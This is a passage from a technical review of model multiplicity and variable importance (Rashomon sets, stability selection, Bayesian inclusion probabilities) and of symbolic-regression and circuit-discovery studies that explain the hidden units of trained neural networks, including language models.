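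| h4 | 0 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |

The highest value for h1 more than quadruples because the class now includes equations such as 2 h1 − h3 + 0.5 h2 − 0.1 h4. This equation's error is only 0.04 because the extra h1 almost cancels the −h3. Shuffling h1 destroys the cancellation and raises the error by 7.92. Few people would choose this equation, but it belongs to the class and fits well enough. The larger class also has infinitely many near-best members, so we can't count them, but the ranges of importance still exist.

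### Importance clouds

Separate ranges for h1 and h3 don't show whether a single near-best model could ignore both. To find out, Dong and Rudin calculate how much each near-best model relies on every variable. Each model becomes a point with one coordinate per variable, and the set of points is the variable importance cloud. Because a cloud with dozens of dimensions can't be viewed directly, they plot two variables at a time.

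In the plot for h1 and h3, four of the six models are at (2, 0) and two are at (0, 1.92). No model is at (0, 0), so a good model has to use either h1 or h3. Plots for correlated variables like these typically slope downwards, because a model that relies less on one variable has to rely more on the other.

Dong and Rudin found a mild version of this pattern in the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Their models predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and they measured a model's reliance on each variable as a ratio. Among good models, the ratio for prior criminal history went as high as 1.13. In those where the ratio for race was near its maximum of 1.05, the ratio for criminal history was only between about 1.025 and 1.075. Some good models didn't use race at all, so a single model that uses race can't show that race is needed for the prediction.

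Dong and Rudin also tried the method on features from VGG16, a trained image recognition network that turned each of 1,572 pictures of cats and dogs into 512 numbers. They fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to tell the two animals apart, with a penalty that left 61 features in use. The regression classified about 74% of the pictures correctly, roughly as many as a small neural network trained on the same numbers. They then sampled 417 near-best models, sorted them into four groups and picked one model from each.

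They changed a picture step by step for each of the four models to increase the model's predicted probability that it showed a dog. The changes for one model created a dog's head in the air above the animal, while those for two others created an eye there. Models with similar accuracy can therefore respond to different parts of a picture. However, all four were new classifiers on top of VGG16, so the experiment shows several ways to use VGG16's features, not how those features depend on one another.

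### Adding resampling

A variable's range of reliance can change a lot when the data change slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues showed this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) with a simulated data set of 124 observations. They drew 500 new samples from it with replacement and found all near-best decision trees for each. Some sets had ten trees and others more than ten thousand. For one variable, the range of reliance was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher would call the variable replaceable based on the first sample but essential based on the second.

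Their method combines the samples. For variable j and any importance value k, it calculates

RID(j, k) = average over samples of (near-best models in which j has importance ≤ k) / (all near-best models)

This gives a distribution of importance. Each sample counts equally, regardless of how many models are in its near-best set, and a model that is near-best in many samples has more influence than one that qualifies only by luck. Donnelly and colleagues show that 738 samples are enough to estimate the formula's value at a given k to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

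The method was tested on four simulated problems with known formulas. The intervals computed from one data set contained the true importance in 95% of the tests on new data. Each competing method almost entirely missed the importance of at least one variable.

In a study of 14,614 cells infected with HIV, the gene LINC00486 had a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero, the highest of the 100 genes considered. Yet in 96.2% of the samples, the range of reliance for this gene included zero. The two figures are compatible because a range includes zero if a single good model does not use the gene, even when most others do.

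In the four-unit example, h1 has an importance above zero in four of the six models and h3 in two, which separates them better than the count of appearances did. But this separation depends on counting duplicate equations separately. With plenty of data, the fit with h1, h2 and h3 gives h3 a coefficient of zero, so it is the same equation as the fit with h1 and h2. The two exact fits are also the same equation as each other. If each distinct equation counts once, h1 and h3 each matter in two out of four. The ranges of importance don't change, because removing duplicates can't alter a minimum or a maximum.

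To connect the distribution with the true formula, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models whose errors are close enough to the true formula's error also have similar importances. In the example, this holds only for tolerances below 0.0396, because above that the set includes equations that use h3 in place of h1.

Resampling matters less for a network with millions of recorded inputs, but models close to the error limit can still be in the set for one sample and out of it for another. With 1,000 inputs and activations that follow a bell-shaped distribution, the measured error of the fit with h2 and h3 would exceed 0.05 in about 40% of samples. In those samples, h3 would appear in three models instead of four, and all the ranges would stay almost the same.

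### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, also resample the data, but they fit only one model at each setting instead of finding all the near-best ones. They mostly use the lasso, a regression whose penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero. The procedure is:

1. Draw half of the rows at random, without repeats.
2. Run the lasso with a range of penalties and record which variables it selects at each penalty.
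3. Repeat this about 100 times. For each variable and penalty, calculate the share of runs that selected the variable.
4. Keep every variable whose highest share, over all penalties, reaches a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

The output is a list of variables with a bound on the expected number of false selections V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

Here p is the number of variables and q is the average number that a run selects at one or more of the penalties. With 4,095 possible predictors and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is one false selection if a run selects 57 variables on average. At a threshold of 0.6, a run must select only about 29 on average for the same bound.

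Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so they knew which were irrelevant. The ordinary lasso, with the penalty chosen for best prediction, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. All six ranked above every shuffled gene when the penalty also varied at random from gene to gene.

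The bound rests on two assumptions. The selection method must do at least as well as random guessing, which is easy to accept. The irrelevant variables must also be exchangeable, meaning the method treats them all alike. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the bound held up very well on real data. In a network, the second assumption fails for the units where it is needed, such as h3. This unit is irrelevant in that it has no weight into g, but a selection method is far more likely to pick it than a unit unrelated to h1.

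Near-copies split the selections between them, just as they split interaction rates. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) attributes this to the fact that the lasso tends to choose only one of a group of highly correlated variables. If three near-copies share the selections equally, all three miss a threshold of 0.6. A lower threshold would include them, but the bound above does not hold for thresholds of 0.5 or less. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) chooses the threshold from the data and recommends a variant by Shah and Samworth for these low values.

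The original bound is also loose. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, explain that it overestimates the number of false selections, so the method often keeps very few variables. They average the selection shares over the penalties instead of taking the highest, which gives bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter. Their method takes no longer to compute and finds considerably more of the relevant variables for the same permitted number of false selections.

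### Posterior inclusion probabilities

Bayesian model averaging uses every model in the class, weighted by its probability given the data. The posterior inclusion probability of variable j is

PIP(j) = sum of p(model | data) over all models that contain j

Weighting models by their posterior probability requires a prior probability for each model and assumptions about the errors. It doesn't require a tolerance for how much worse than the best model a model may be, because inaccurate models automatically get a small weight.

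A small difference in error can make one model far more probable than another. Suppose there are 100 inputs and h4 is missing from the recordings, so its contribution to g acts like noise. If all subsets are equally probable beforehand, a model's probability is roughly proportional to exp(−BIC/2). The fit with h2 and h3 is about 10³⁵ times less probable than the fit with h1 and h2, although their errors differ by only 0.04. If adding h3 to h1 and h2 brings no improvement, the fit with all three units is about ten times less probable than the fit with h1 and h2. The inclusion probabilities are therefore practically 100% for h1 and h2, and about 9% for h3.

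This result depends on h1 being in the recordings. If h1 is missing, the same calculation gives h3 a probability of practically 100%.

When there are many variables, even the most probable model can have a tiny probability. *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (2016) recommends inclusion probabilities in such cases, because they add up the evidence from many models. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, show that the best single linear model for prediction is often the one that contains exactly the variables with an inclusion probability of at least one half. This model often differs from the most probable one.

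This rule can also fail when units are near-copies of each other. If three near-copies share the probability equally, each falls below one half. Joint probabilities reveal the problem, because two units that each have a probability near one half but almost never occur in the same model are probably substitutes.

### Sets too large to list

Finding every near-best model is feasible for four units but not for thousands. Suppose we add 4,091 irrelevant units to the predictors h1 to h4. We can include each one in any of the six fits with a coefficient of zero, so each one doubles the number of near-best models, for a total of about 10¹²³². Each irrelevant unit then appears in half of these models, exactly as often as h4.

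Penalizing size helps, but often not enough. If each unit in a fit adds 0.02 to its error, the fit with h1 and h2 has the lowest total, 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.05, fits that add two irrelevant units to h1 and h2 still qualify, and there are more than eight million pairs of irrelevant units.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) divides methods into those that list the whole set of near-best models, those that sample from it and those that search it for a model with a particular property. Complete lists are possible mainly for simple classes of model such as small decision trees, which predict by asking a few yes-or-no questions. Even these classes grow quickly with the number of variables. Six yes-or-no variables give 64 possible inputs and 2⁶⁴ ways to assign a yes-or-no prediction to every input.

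The recent progress is mostly in decision trees:

- *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees in order of quality, so a user can stop at any time.
- Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of a complete list and reduce time and memory by orders of magnitude. They report that their program regularly finds almost the whole set.
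- Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, list the trees exactly for continuous variables. Earlier programs first had to turn each number into a series of yes-or-no variables, such as whether it exceeds 0.5. Activations are continuous, so this removes a step that would either restrict the trees or enlarge the search.

A partial list of near-best models may be enough to rank variables by importance. In the SORTeD experiments, the ranking from the single best tree sometimes bore no resemblance to the ranking from 10,000 trees. On a data set called "bank", the rank correlation between the two was −0.22 (1 would mean the same order). With the best 100 trees, the correlation rose to 0.64, and the five most important variables were the same as with 10,000. On 17 data sets, the correlation between the rankings from 100 and 10,000 trees was at least 0.7.

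*Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) starts from the near-best models and samples outwards to estimate the probabilities of all models. Inclusion probabilities summed over only the near-best set would leave out the many less probable models outside it.

Model class reliance needs only the lowest and highest importance values, so it doesn't require a list of every near-best model. Fisher and colleagues calculate these values efficiently for linear models but leave the problem open for classes of neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes similar work on other model classes, including MOSS, a method that finds the best trade-offs between accuracy, simplicity and stability for sets of rules.

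When neither a list nor an exact calculation is possible, an ordinary search still gives part of the answer. The range of importance across any collection of near-best equations can't be wider than the range across the full set, so one near-best equation without h1 is enough to prove that h1 is replaceable at that tolerance. But failing to find a near-best equation without h2 doesn't prove that h2 is essential, since a longer search might find one.

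## What equation searches inside trained networks have found

Researchers have been fitting equations to trained networks since at least 2020, mostly in physics, where they hope the network has learned a law that can be written as an equation. Some take a hidden unit as the target, and others take the network's final output. The predictors are usually the network's inputs and occasionally other hidden units. Most papers report one equation per target, even when the search produced a whole front.

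### Forces in the messages of a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for much of the later work with *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They used graph networks, which treat particles as points and interactions as links. A small network called the edge model takes the properties of two particles and produces a list of numbers called the message. A second network, the node model, predicts a particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages it receives. The equations fitted to the messages matched the known force laws. The same approach led to a new formula for the density of dark matter haloes that did better than those designed by hand.

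There is a reason to expect forces in the messages. If we leave mass aside, the node model has to turn one message into one force when a particle has a single neighbour. With several neighbours, the forces add up and so do the messages. The node model φ must therefore satisfy

φ(message a + message b) = φ(message a) + φ(message b)

which makes it linear in the messages. If a message also has as many numbers as the force has directions, the relationship can run backwards, and each number in the message is a weighted sum of the force's components.

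The structure of the network also makes the search easier. Suppose the edge model and the node model each have 1,000 plausible equations. A search on the raw data would consider a million combinations, whereas separate searches on the two models would consider 2,000 equations in total.

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment with four particles moving in two dimensions and four kinds of force. Their program, also called SymTorch, records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network and passes them to PySR. For each network, they searched for equations that predict two message components from the distances Δx, Δy and r between the particles, their masses m1 and m2, and their charges. The researchers calculated the distances themselves, so the search didn't have to identify distance as relevant.

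The researchers trained five versions of the network for each force, each with eight message components. In the table, a component counts as recovered if its equation had the right form, even if the equation included a small extra constant or covered only one direction.

| Message in the network | Error in predicted acceleration, 1/r² force | Components recovered, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 numbers | 24.1 | 4 |
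| 2 numbers | 25.3 | 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 21.7 | 6 |
| 100 numbers, with random noise and a penalty | 57.8 | 4 |
| 100 numbers, pruned to 2 during training | 23.8 | 8 |

The first network predicts about as well as the last, but only half of its equations have the right form. It has 98 more numbers than it needs, and nothing in its training discourages spreading a force over many of them. Good predictions therefore don't indicate that a network's units will have short equations.

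For one component of the pruned network with the 1/r² force, Tan and colleagues print the whole front of 11 equations. These are seven of them, without their constant factors and offsets:

| Complexity | Form of the equation | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | constant | 0.0888 |
| 8 | Δx / r | 0.0880 |
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 |
| 14 | m2 Δx / r³ | 0.0513 |
| 16 | m2 (Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 |
| 18 | m2 (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 |
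| 20 | (m2 + 0.06) (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 |

An inverse-square force has the components Δx/r³ and Δy/r³, multiplied by the masses, so the equation with complexity 18 is a mixture of the two directions, as the argument about linearity predicts. PySR's score also narrowly selects that equation, which scores 0.35, while the equation before it scores 0.34.

Tan and colleagues report a front complete enough to count each variable's appearances, though they did not do so themselves. Across all 11 equations, the interaction rates are 0.37 for Δx, 0.26 for r, 0.19 each for Δy and m2, and zero for the other mass and the two charges. The count therefore identifies the right four predictors. The differences between their rates mean much less, because 8 of the 27 appearances come from four equations that reduce the error by little more than 1% compared with a constant. These equations also help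 to give Δx twice the rate of Δy, although an accurate equation needs both.

The zero for m1, the mass of the particle that receives the message, is correct for the edge model but would mislead someone who wanted the law of gravity. The force depends on both masses, but dividing it by m1 to get the acceleration cancels m1. Either model can do this division, and here the edge model apparently did. An equation for a hidden unit describes how one network split up the calculation, and another network could split it differently.

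Sometimes a network has no single law to recover. Tan and colleagues contrast the graph networks with the transformers (the type of network behind language models) in a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* These transformers accurately predicted the motion of planets, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of them Newton's.

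### One formula for each layer

Graph networks give the researcher an obvious place to look. For an ordinary network, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, tried to describe every layer at once. Their program, SRNet, approximates the activations of layer i by

h(i) ≈ w(i) × f(h(i−1)) + b(i)

Here f is one formula for the whole layer, and its predictors are the units of the previous layer. The lists w(i) and b(i) contain a weight and a constant for each unit. A genetic search looks for the formulas of all layers together, and a numerical optimiser sets the weights and constants.

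Luo and colleagues tested this on 17 networks. Twelve had learned known mathematical functions and had two or three hidden layers of three to five neurons each. The other five were classifiers with up to 200 neurons in a layer. The program ran 30 times on each network, and the published tables give one formula per layer.

The formulas for the hidden layers of the small networks generally had low average errors, but individual errors could be large. In a network trained on 2 sin(x) cos(y), the formula for the second hidden layer had a mean squared error of 0.0014. On one of the inputs Luo and colleagues show, the layer's three neurons had the values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, while the formula gave 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. For two other networks, the output formula had an error above 1.

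Combining the layers' formulas gives a formula for the whole network. For a network trained on 2 sin(x) cos(y), the result was 1.69 sin(x) − 0.01 y + 0.002. The number 1.69 is almost exactly the average of 2 cos(y) over the range of the training data, so the formula practically has the average of cos(y) in place of cos(y). The error may come from the network or from the formula, and only comparing the two while y varies would show which. Combined formulas also grow quickly, and the one for a network with three hidden layers was too long for the main text of the paper.

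SRNet's equations are not suitable for a dependency map, even though their predictors are hidden units. SRNet has only one formula per layer, so it describes all of a layer's units as scaled and shifted copies of the same function. The next formula uses these approximated values, not the recorded ones, so any unit with a nonzero weight can replace any other after rescaling.

SRNet was applied to a classifier that predicts income from census data and has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its formula for the second layer contains only unit 85 of the first, and its output formula divides unit 41 of the second layer by unit 31. A different run could produce formulas with three other units that describe exactly the same function. The unit numbers therefore don't indicate which neurons matter, and counting how often each unit appears over many runs would mostly measure chance.

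The inputs in the formulas are more informative. The income formula uses only family relationship, race and capital gains, and it classified all the test points correctly. But every method that Luo and colleagues compared scored 100% on two of the other classifiers, so some of these tests were easy. On a network that classifies mushrooms, SRNet found a sum of four inputs. Its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 98.2% for MAPLE, which fits separate models to small regions of the data.

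### Different formulas for the same information

A formula can also be needlessly complicated because it reproduces a neuron's values too literally. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a point lies inside a circle. Its last neuron could compute x1² + x2², or the cube of that sum, or its exponential. With a suitable threshold, all of them give the same decisions. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, argues that a neuron like this is known only up to a transformation:

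f(x) = φ(g(x))

where f is the neuron's value, g is the simple quantity behind it, and φ is any smooth function that can be inverted. Anyone can record f exactly. But the network had no reason to choose a simple φ, so the shortest accurate equation for f may be long even if g is short.

The solution is to compare gradients, which are lists of a function's slopes with respect to each input. By the chain rule,

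gradient of f = φ′(g(x)) × gradient of g

so the two gradients always lie along the same line, and only their lengths depend on φ. Wetzel therefore calculates the neuron's gradient at each data point, scales it to length 1, and searches for an equation whose scaled gradients match. Take g = x1² + x2² and a neuron that computes its cube. At the point (1, 2), the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of the neuron is (150, 300). Scaled to length 1, both are (0.45, 0.89). The search can find the sum of squares without ever fitting the cube.

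If φ is a decreasing function, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and the comparison has to allow for this. The method doesn't work for a neuron that depends on only one input, since every scaled gradient is then 1 or −1. Neurons with ReLU activations cause numerical problems near zero, where the slope jumps, so Wetzel recommends a smooth alternative, ELU. He also recommends removing the sigmoid that turns the last neuron's value into a probability.

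This matters more for reading the equations than for counting. The factor φ′ multiplies all the slopes equally, so the transformation can't change which inputs the neuron depends on, and exact equations for f and g contain the same inputs. But a search is more likely to find the shorter equation, and an approximate equation for f may need extra terms that bring in irrelevant predictors.

Wetzel's method can be applied to any neuron, including those in hidden layers, but it analyzes one neuron at a time. It doesn't separate quantities that are mixed together in a neuron. If applied to the message component in the graph network, it would still find a combination of Δx and Δy, because the component contains that combination.

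### Equations between hidden coordinates

Mixing has a larger effect when the predictors are hidden units too. Tan and colleagues used the Lorenz system, three equations for chaotic motion in which small errors grow quickly, as an example. They turned its three variables into ten random weighted sums and trained a network on those. The first layer compresses the ten sums to three hidden coordinates. A small network with two layers of 64 neurons then predicts how fast each coordinate changes, and a last layer converts the result back to ten numbers.

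The targets were the three rates of change and the predictors were the three hidden coordinates, so these equations relate hidden values to one another. SymTorch kept one equation for each target. When Tan and colleagues ran the equations forward in time and undid the mixing, they got the two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system.

All three coordinates appear in all three equations, but in the original system the first variable's rate of change doesn't depend on the third variable. The first layer could learn any mixture of the variables, and in most mixtures each coordinate's rate of change depends on all three coordinates. A dependency map of these coordinates would therefore have no gaps, although a map of the original system would have one.

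On a later part of the trajectory used for training, the network's mean squared error was 8.2. Replacing the small network with the equations raised it to 15.7, and retraining the first and last layers around the equations lowered it to 12.7. All three errors are tiny compared with the variance of about 8,600. On 200 new trajectories, both versions with equations did substantially better than the original network. This makes them useful for predicting the Lorenz system, but it also means that the equations leave out something the network does, including whatever makes it worse on new trajectories, so they don't fully describe it.

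Principal components are another kind of hidden coordinate. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The data covered 3,363 nuclei. The networks first turn each number into a long list of values. In a plot of the first three principal components of these lists, the proton numbers and the neutron numbers each lay in order along a helix.

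Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one. The equation predicted three components from the proton or neutron number, and they chose its form by eye instead of searching for it. Making the helix longer shifted the network's predicted binding energies by a constant amount, much like the largest term in the standard physics formula, which is proportional to the total number of protons and neutrons. Making it wider sharpened the curves in the predictions, which they think corresponds to the term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons. They also compared features from the second-to-last layer with terms from nuclear theory.

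They address the objection that principal components can show waves where the data have none. To check that the components mattered to the network, they kept the first few, set the rest to zero, and passed the result through the remaining layers. A relatively small number of components preserved most of the accuracy. They also argue that the patterns differ from those noise would produce.

### Replacing layers of a language model

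The largest network in the studies by Tan and colleagues is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each of its 28 layers contains a block of ordinary neurons that receives 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960, and returns 1,536. That is far too many numbers for symbolic regression, so Tan and colleagues compressed the block's input to 32 principal components and its output to 8. PySR then searched for eight equations per block, using 6,000 samples. SymTorch kept one equation for each output component and replaced the block with them.

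They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, roughly as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The table shows how much perplexity rose as they replaced more blocks, starting with the blocks whose replacement did the least harm.

| Blocks changed | Replaced with equations | Compressed, but original block kept | Skipped | Gain in speed with equations |
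| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

Replacing four blocks also cut memory use by 10.7%. The abstract of an earlier version of *SymTorch* gave only one speed figure, an 8.3% gain.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the quality loss comes from the compression and not from the equations, because the two columns are nearly the same. The columns stay close for up to three replaced blocks. With more, the equations do better than the original blocks on compressed data, perhaps because the original blocks perform poorly on inputs that earlier replacements have distorted.

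Skipping the first block worsens performance by 0.57, and replacing it with equations recovers only 0.12 of that. The selection deliberately started with the blocks the model needs least, so the equations had little to explain. Nearly all the gain in speed comes from removing the blocks, since skipping four of them makes the model 10.3% faster. No experiment replaces a block with its average output, which would show how much the eight equations improve on eight constants.

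Three of the 28 blocks were much harder to replace than the others. Replacing any one of the other 25 raised the perplexity by between 0.4 and 1.3, while replacing the last block raised it by 6.3 and replacing the first raised it by 107. In the second block, compression alone added 4.8, but compression with equations added 1,982. The equations may include reciprocals and exponentials, which can give enormous values on inputs unlike the 6,000 samples, and a few such values would ruin the predictions.

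Tan and colleagues also say that the versions with one to seven replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among open models of similar size. Their measurements support this only for up to four replaced blocks. With five, the model processes 5,302 tokens per second at a perplexity of 14.21, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct processes 6,048 at the same perplexity. These comparisons are rough because the models divide text into tokens differently.

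These results are of limited use for interpretability. Equations between principal components don't identify any neuron or learned feature, and perplexity doesn't measure how faithfully the equations reproduce the block.

### Equations for a network's answers

The search is easier when the target is a whole network and the predictors are its inputs. Tan and colleagues did this with small networks that had learned to solve physics problems from ten data points and the governing equation. For the temperature of a cooling rod, the search returned sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t), and the constants in the exact solution are 3.142 and 1.974. The search found the right form in all three problems they tried.

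They also asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six digits. They then searched for equations that reproduce the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In every task but counting, the correct equation was on the front, but PySR's score selected another. For multiplication, it chose

x1 × (x0 + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x0)))

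which is the correct product plus an extra term. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as systematic errors of the model. But a sine wave that repeats about every six numbers has no obvious connection with decimal multiplication, and the term may just fit a few individual mistakes.

The equation for counting uses only the first four digits of the string. The model may have ignored the last two, or the search may have failed to find an equation that includes them. If every accurate equation from many searches left out the last two digits, the first explanation would be much more convincing.

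When no short equation fits a network everywhere, a researcher can fit one near a single input. SLIME, a method by Fong and Motani that SymTorch includes, fits the equation to points sampled around the input and similar examples from the real data. Tan and colleagues applied it at five points to a network that predicts house prices from eight variables. The five equations differ, but two of the variables appear in all of them and a third appears in four. Counting how often each variable appears in such local equations could show which variables matter everywhere and which matter only in some places. These equations are too inaccurate to rely on, because at three of the five points their weighted R² was negative, which means a constant would have fitted better. They were still far closer to the network than the linear equations of LIME, an older method.

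### Fifty searches on one network

The published result closest to an interaction rate for a trained network comes from a forecasting study, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). In it, 15 language models estimated the probability that statements from a prediction market would turn out true. Douven trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons to combine the 15 estimates into one. He then ran 50 separate searches for equations that reproduce the network's output from its 15 inputs, using the 196 statements for which all 15 estimates were available.

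He examined the front from every run and reports how often the runs selected each input:

| Input (estimates by) | Share of the 50 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Phi-4 14B | 100% each |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
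| Gemma 2 9B | 0% |

Douven asked whether the network simply relies on the most accurate models. The table suggests that it doesn't, because the inputs selected every time include three of the four least accurate models as well as the four most accurate. He thinks the network uses differences between the models' errors. The weights of a separate logistic regression are consistent with this, since models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights. With only 15 models, though, the correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance.

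All 50 runs used the same 196 rows and the same trained network, so their results vary only because the search is random. The shares don't distinguish much among the leading inputs, because a run selected 11 of the 15 on average and the shares, like plain interaction rates, ignore the size of a term.

The table is about inputs and not about whole formulas, so it doesn't show how often a particular equation recurred. Douven does single out the simplest useful formula on the front:

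σ(Gemini Pro's estimate − Claude Haiku's estimate)

where σ is the sigmoid function. He tested it against the actual outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, for which lower is better. On 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended, the formula scored 0.243 and the average of the 15 estimates scored 0.313. A version of the network trained only on older questions scored 0.264.

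Douven takes the formula's result as a strong sign that a few complementary error patterns account for the benefit of combining the models. But a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The formula's answers always fall between 27% and 73%, and this narrow range alone explains much of its advantage over the average. The scores also don't measure how closely the formula matches the network.

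### The missing map of hidden units

These studies differ in what their equations connect and in how many equations they report.

| Study | Target | Predictors | What the study reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues, particles | hidden message components | inputs | one equation per component, one front as an example |
| Luo and colleagues | all units in each layer | approximated units of the previous layer | one formula per layer |
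| Kitouni and colleagues | principal components of hidden values | inputs | one curve chosen by eye |
| Tan and colleagues, Lorenz system | rates of change of hidden coordinates | hidden coordinates | one equation per target |
| Tan and colleagues, language model | 8 components of a block's output | 32 components of its input | one equation per component |
| Douven | final output | inputs | how often 50 searches selected each input |

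The studies that use hidden units as predictors keep one equation per target. Only one study summarises many searches, and it doesn't use hidden units as predictors. No published study appears to combine these approaches by searching repeatedly for equations for each hidden unit and counting which other hidden units appear in them. Related work could exist under other names, since researchers in physics, machine learning and genetic programming describe such fits in different terms.

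A first attempt could use one of the small networks that Luo and colleagues trained. Some have two hidden layers of three sigmoid neurons, so a map from the first layer to the second has only nine entries. The exact equation for a second-layer neuron is a sigmoid of a weighted sum and has about 18 nodes, well within PySR's default limit. Searches of the kind that Tan and colleagues ran took 5 to 15 minutes each on a laptop, so 50 runs for each of the three neurons would take about a day. Because the weights are known, a researcher could check whether the units with high rates are the ones with large weights.

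## When many circuits explain the same behaviour

Several groups have used sets of circuits, rather than equations, as candidate models of trained networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour. Unlike an equation, which can include a unit that has no connection to its target, as happened with h3, a circuit contains only connections that exist in the network. But many subsets of the same network may each produce the behaviour on their own, so researchers still have to choose between candidates that fit about equally well.

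### How researchers find circuits

A standard test case is indirect object identification. The network reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers picture the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are the blocks of neurons and the attention heads, which move information from one token to another. An edge runs from a node to each later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that appears in many of these studies, has about 32,500 edges. The aim is to find a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour after the researcher switches off all the others. There are several ways to search:

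- ACDC works backwards from the output and tries removing each edge. If the output hardly changes, the edge stays out.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, then keeps the edges with the largest results.
- Edge Pruning and DiscoGP give each edge an on/off switch and train the switches, with a penalty on the number left on.

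A component downstream of a removed edge still needs an input value. Researchers use the value from an altered prompt, an average value, or zero.

The circuits that come out of such searches are candidate models. Their complexity is the number of edges, and their accuracy is their fidelity to the full network. One simple measure is

circuit error = share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers

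so circuits have a Pareto front and a near-best set, just as regressions do. EAP ranks the edges only once, so its circuit with 200 edges contains its circuit with 100. A front built this way has very little variety.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt instead of a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a replacement model, in which more readable components called cross-layer transcoders replace the blocks of neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders miss. According to the documentation of the open-source program *circuit-tracer*, the edges are the direct effects of one node on another. In the four-unit example, h2 has a weight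 of 0.5, so its direct effect on g would be 1.5 on an input where h2 is 3.

A program calculates these effects without any search, so a given replacement model yields one graph per prompt. But a replacement model trained from other starting weights could have different features, which would change the graph. The graphs also reveal a model's steps only partially, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) notes.

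### Every circuit in a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria leave only one acceptable explanation, a property they call identifiability. They used networks small enough to try every circuit. One had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which gives 18 connections and 262,144 subsets of connections. Trying every subset is infeasible for GPT-2 small, where the number of subsets has almost 10,000 digits.

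For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can begin with either. If they begin with the place, they first look for a circuit and then interpret its neurons. Méloux's team ran each circuit on its own, and 85 circuits made no errors. For each of these, the team looked for ways of assigning logic gates to all the neurons consistent with the recorded activations, and found 536 on average.

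Many circuits can explain the same behaviour partly because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 0.5 or 1 when none, one or both of its inputs are on. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as 1, and AND if only those above 0.7 do.

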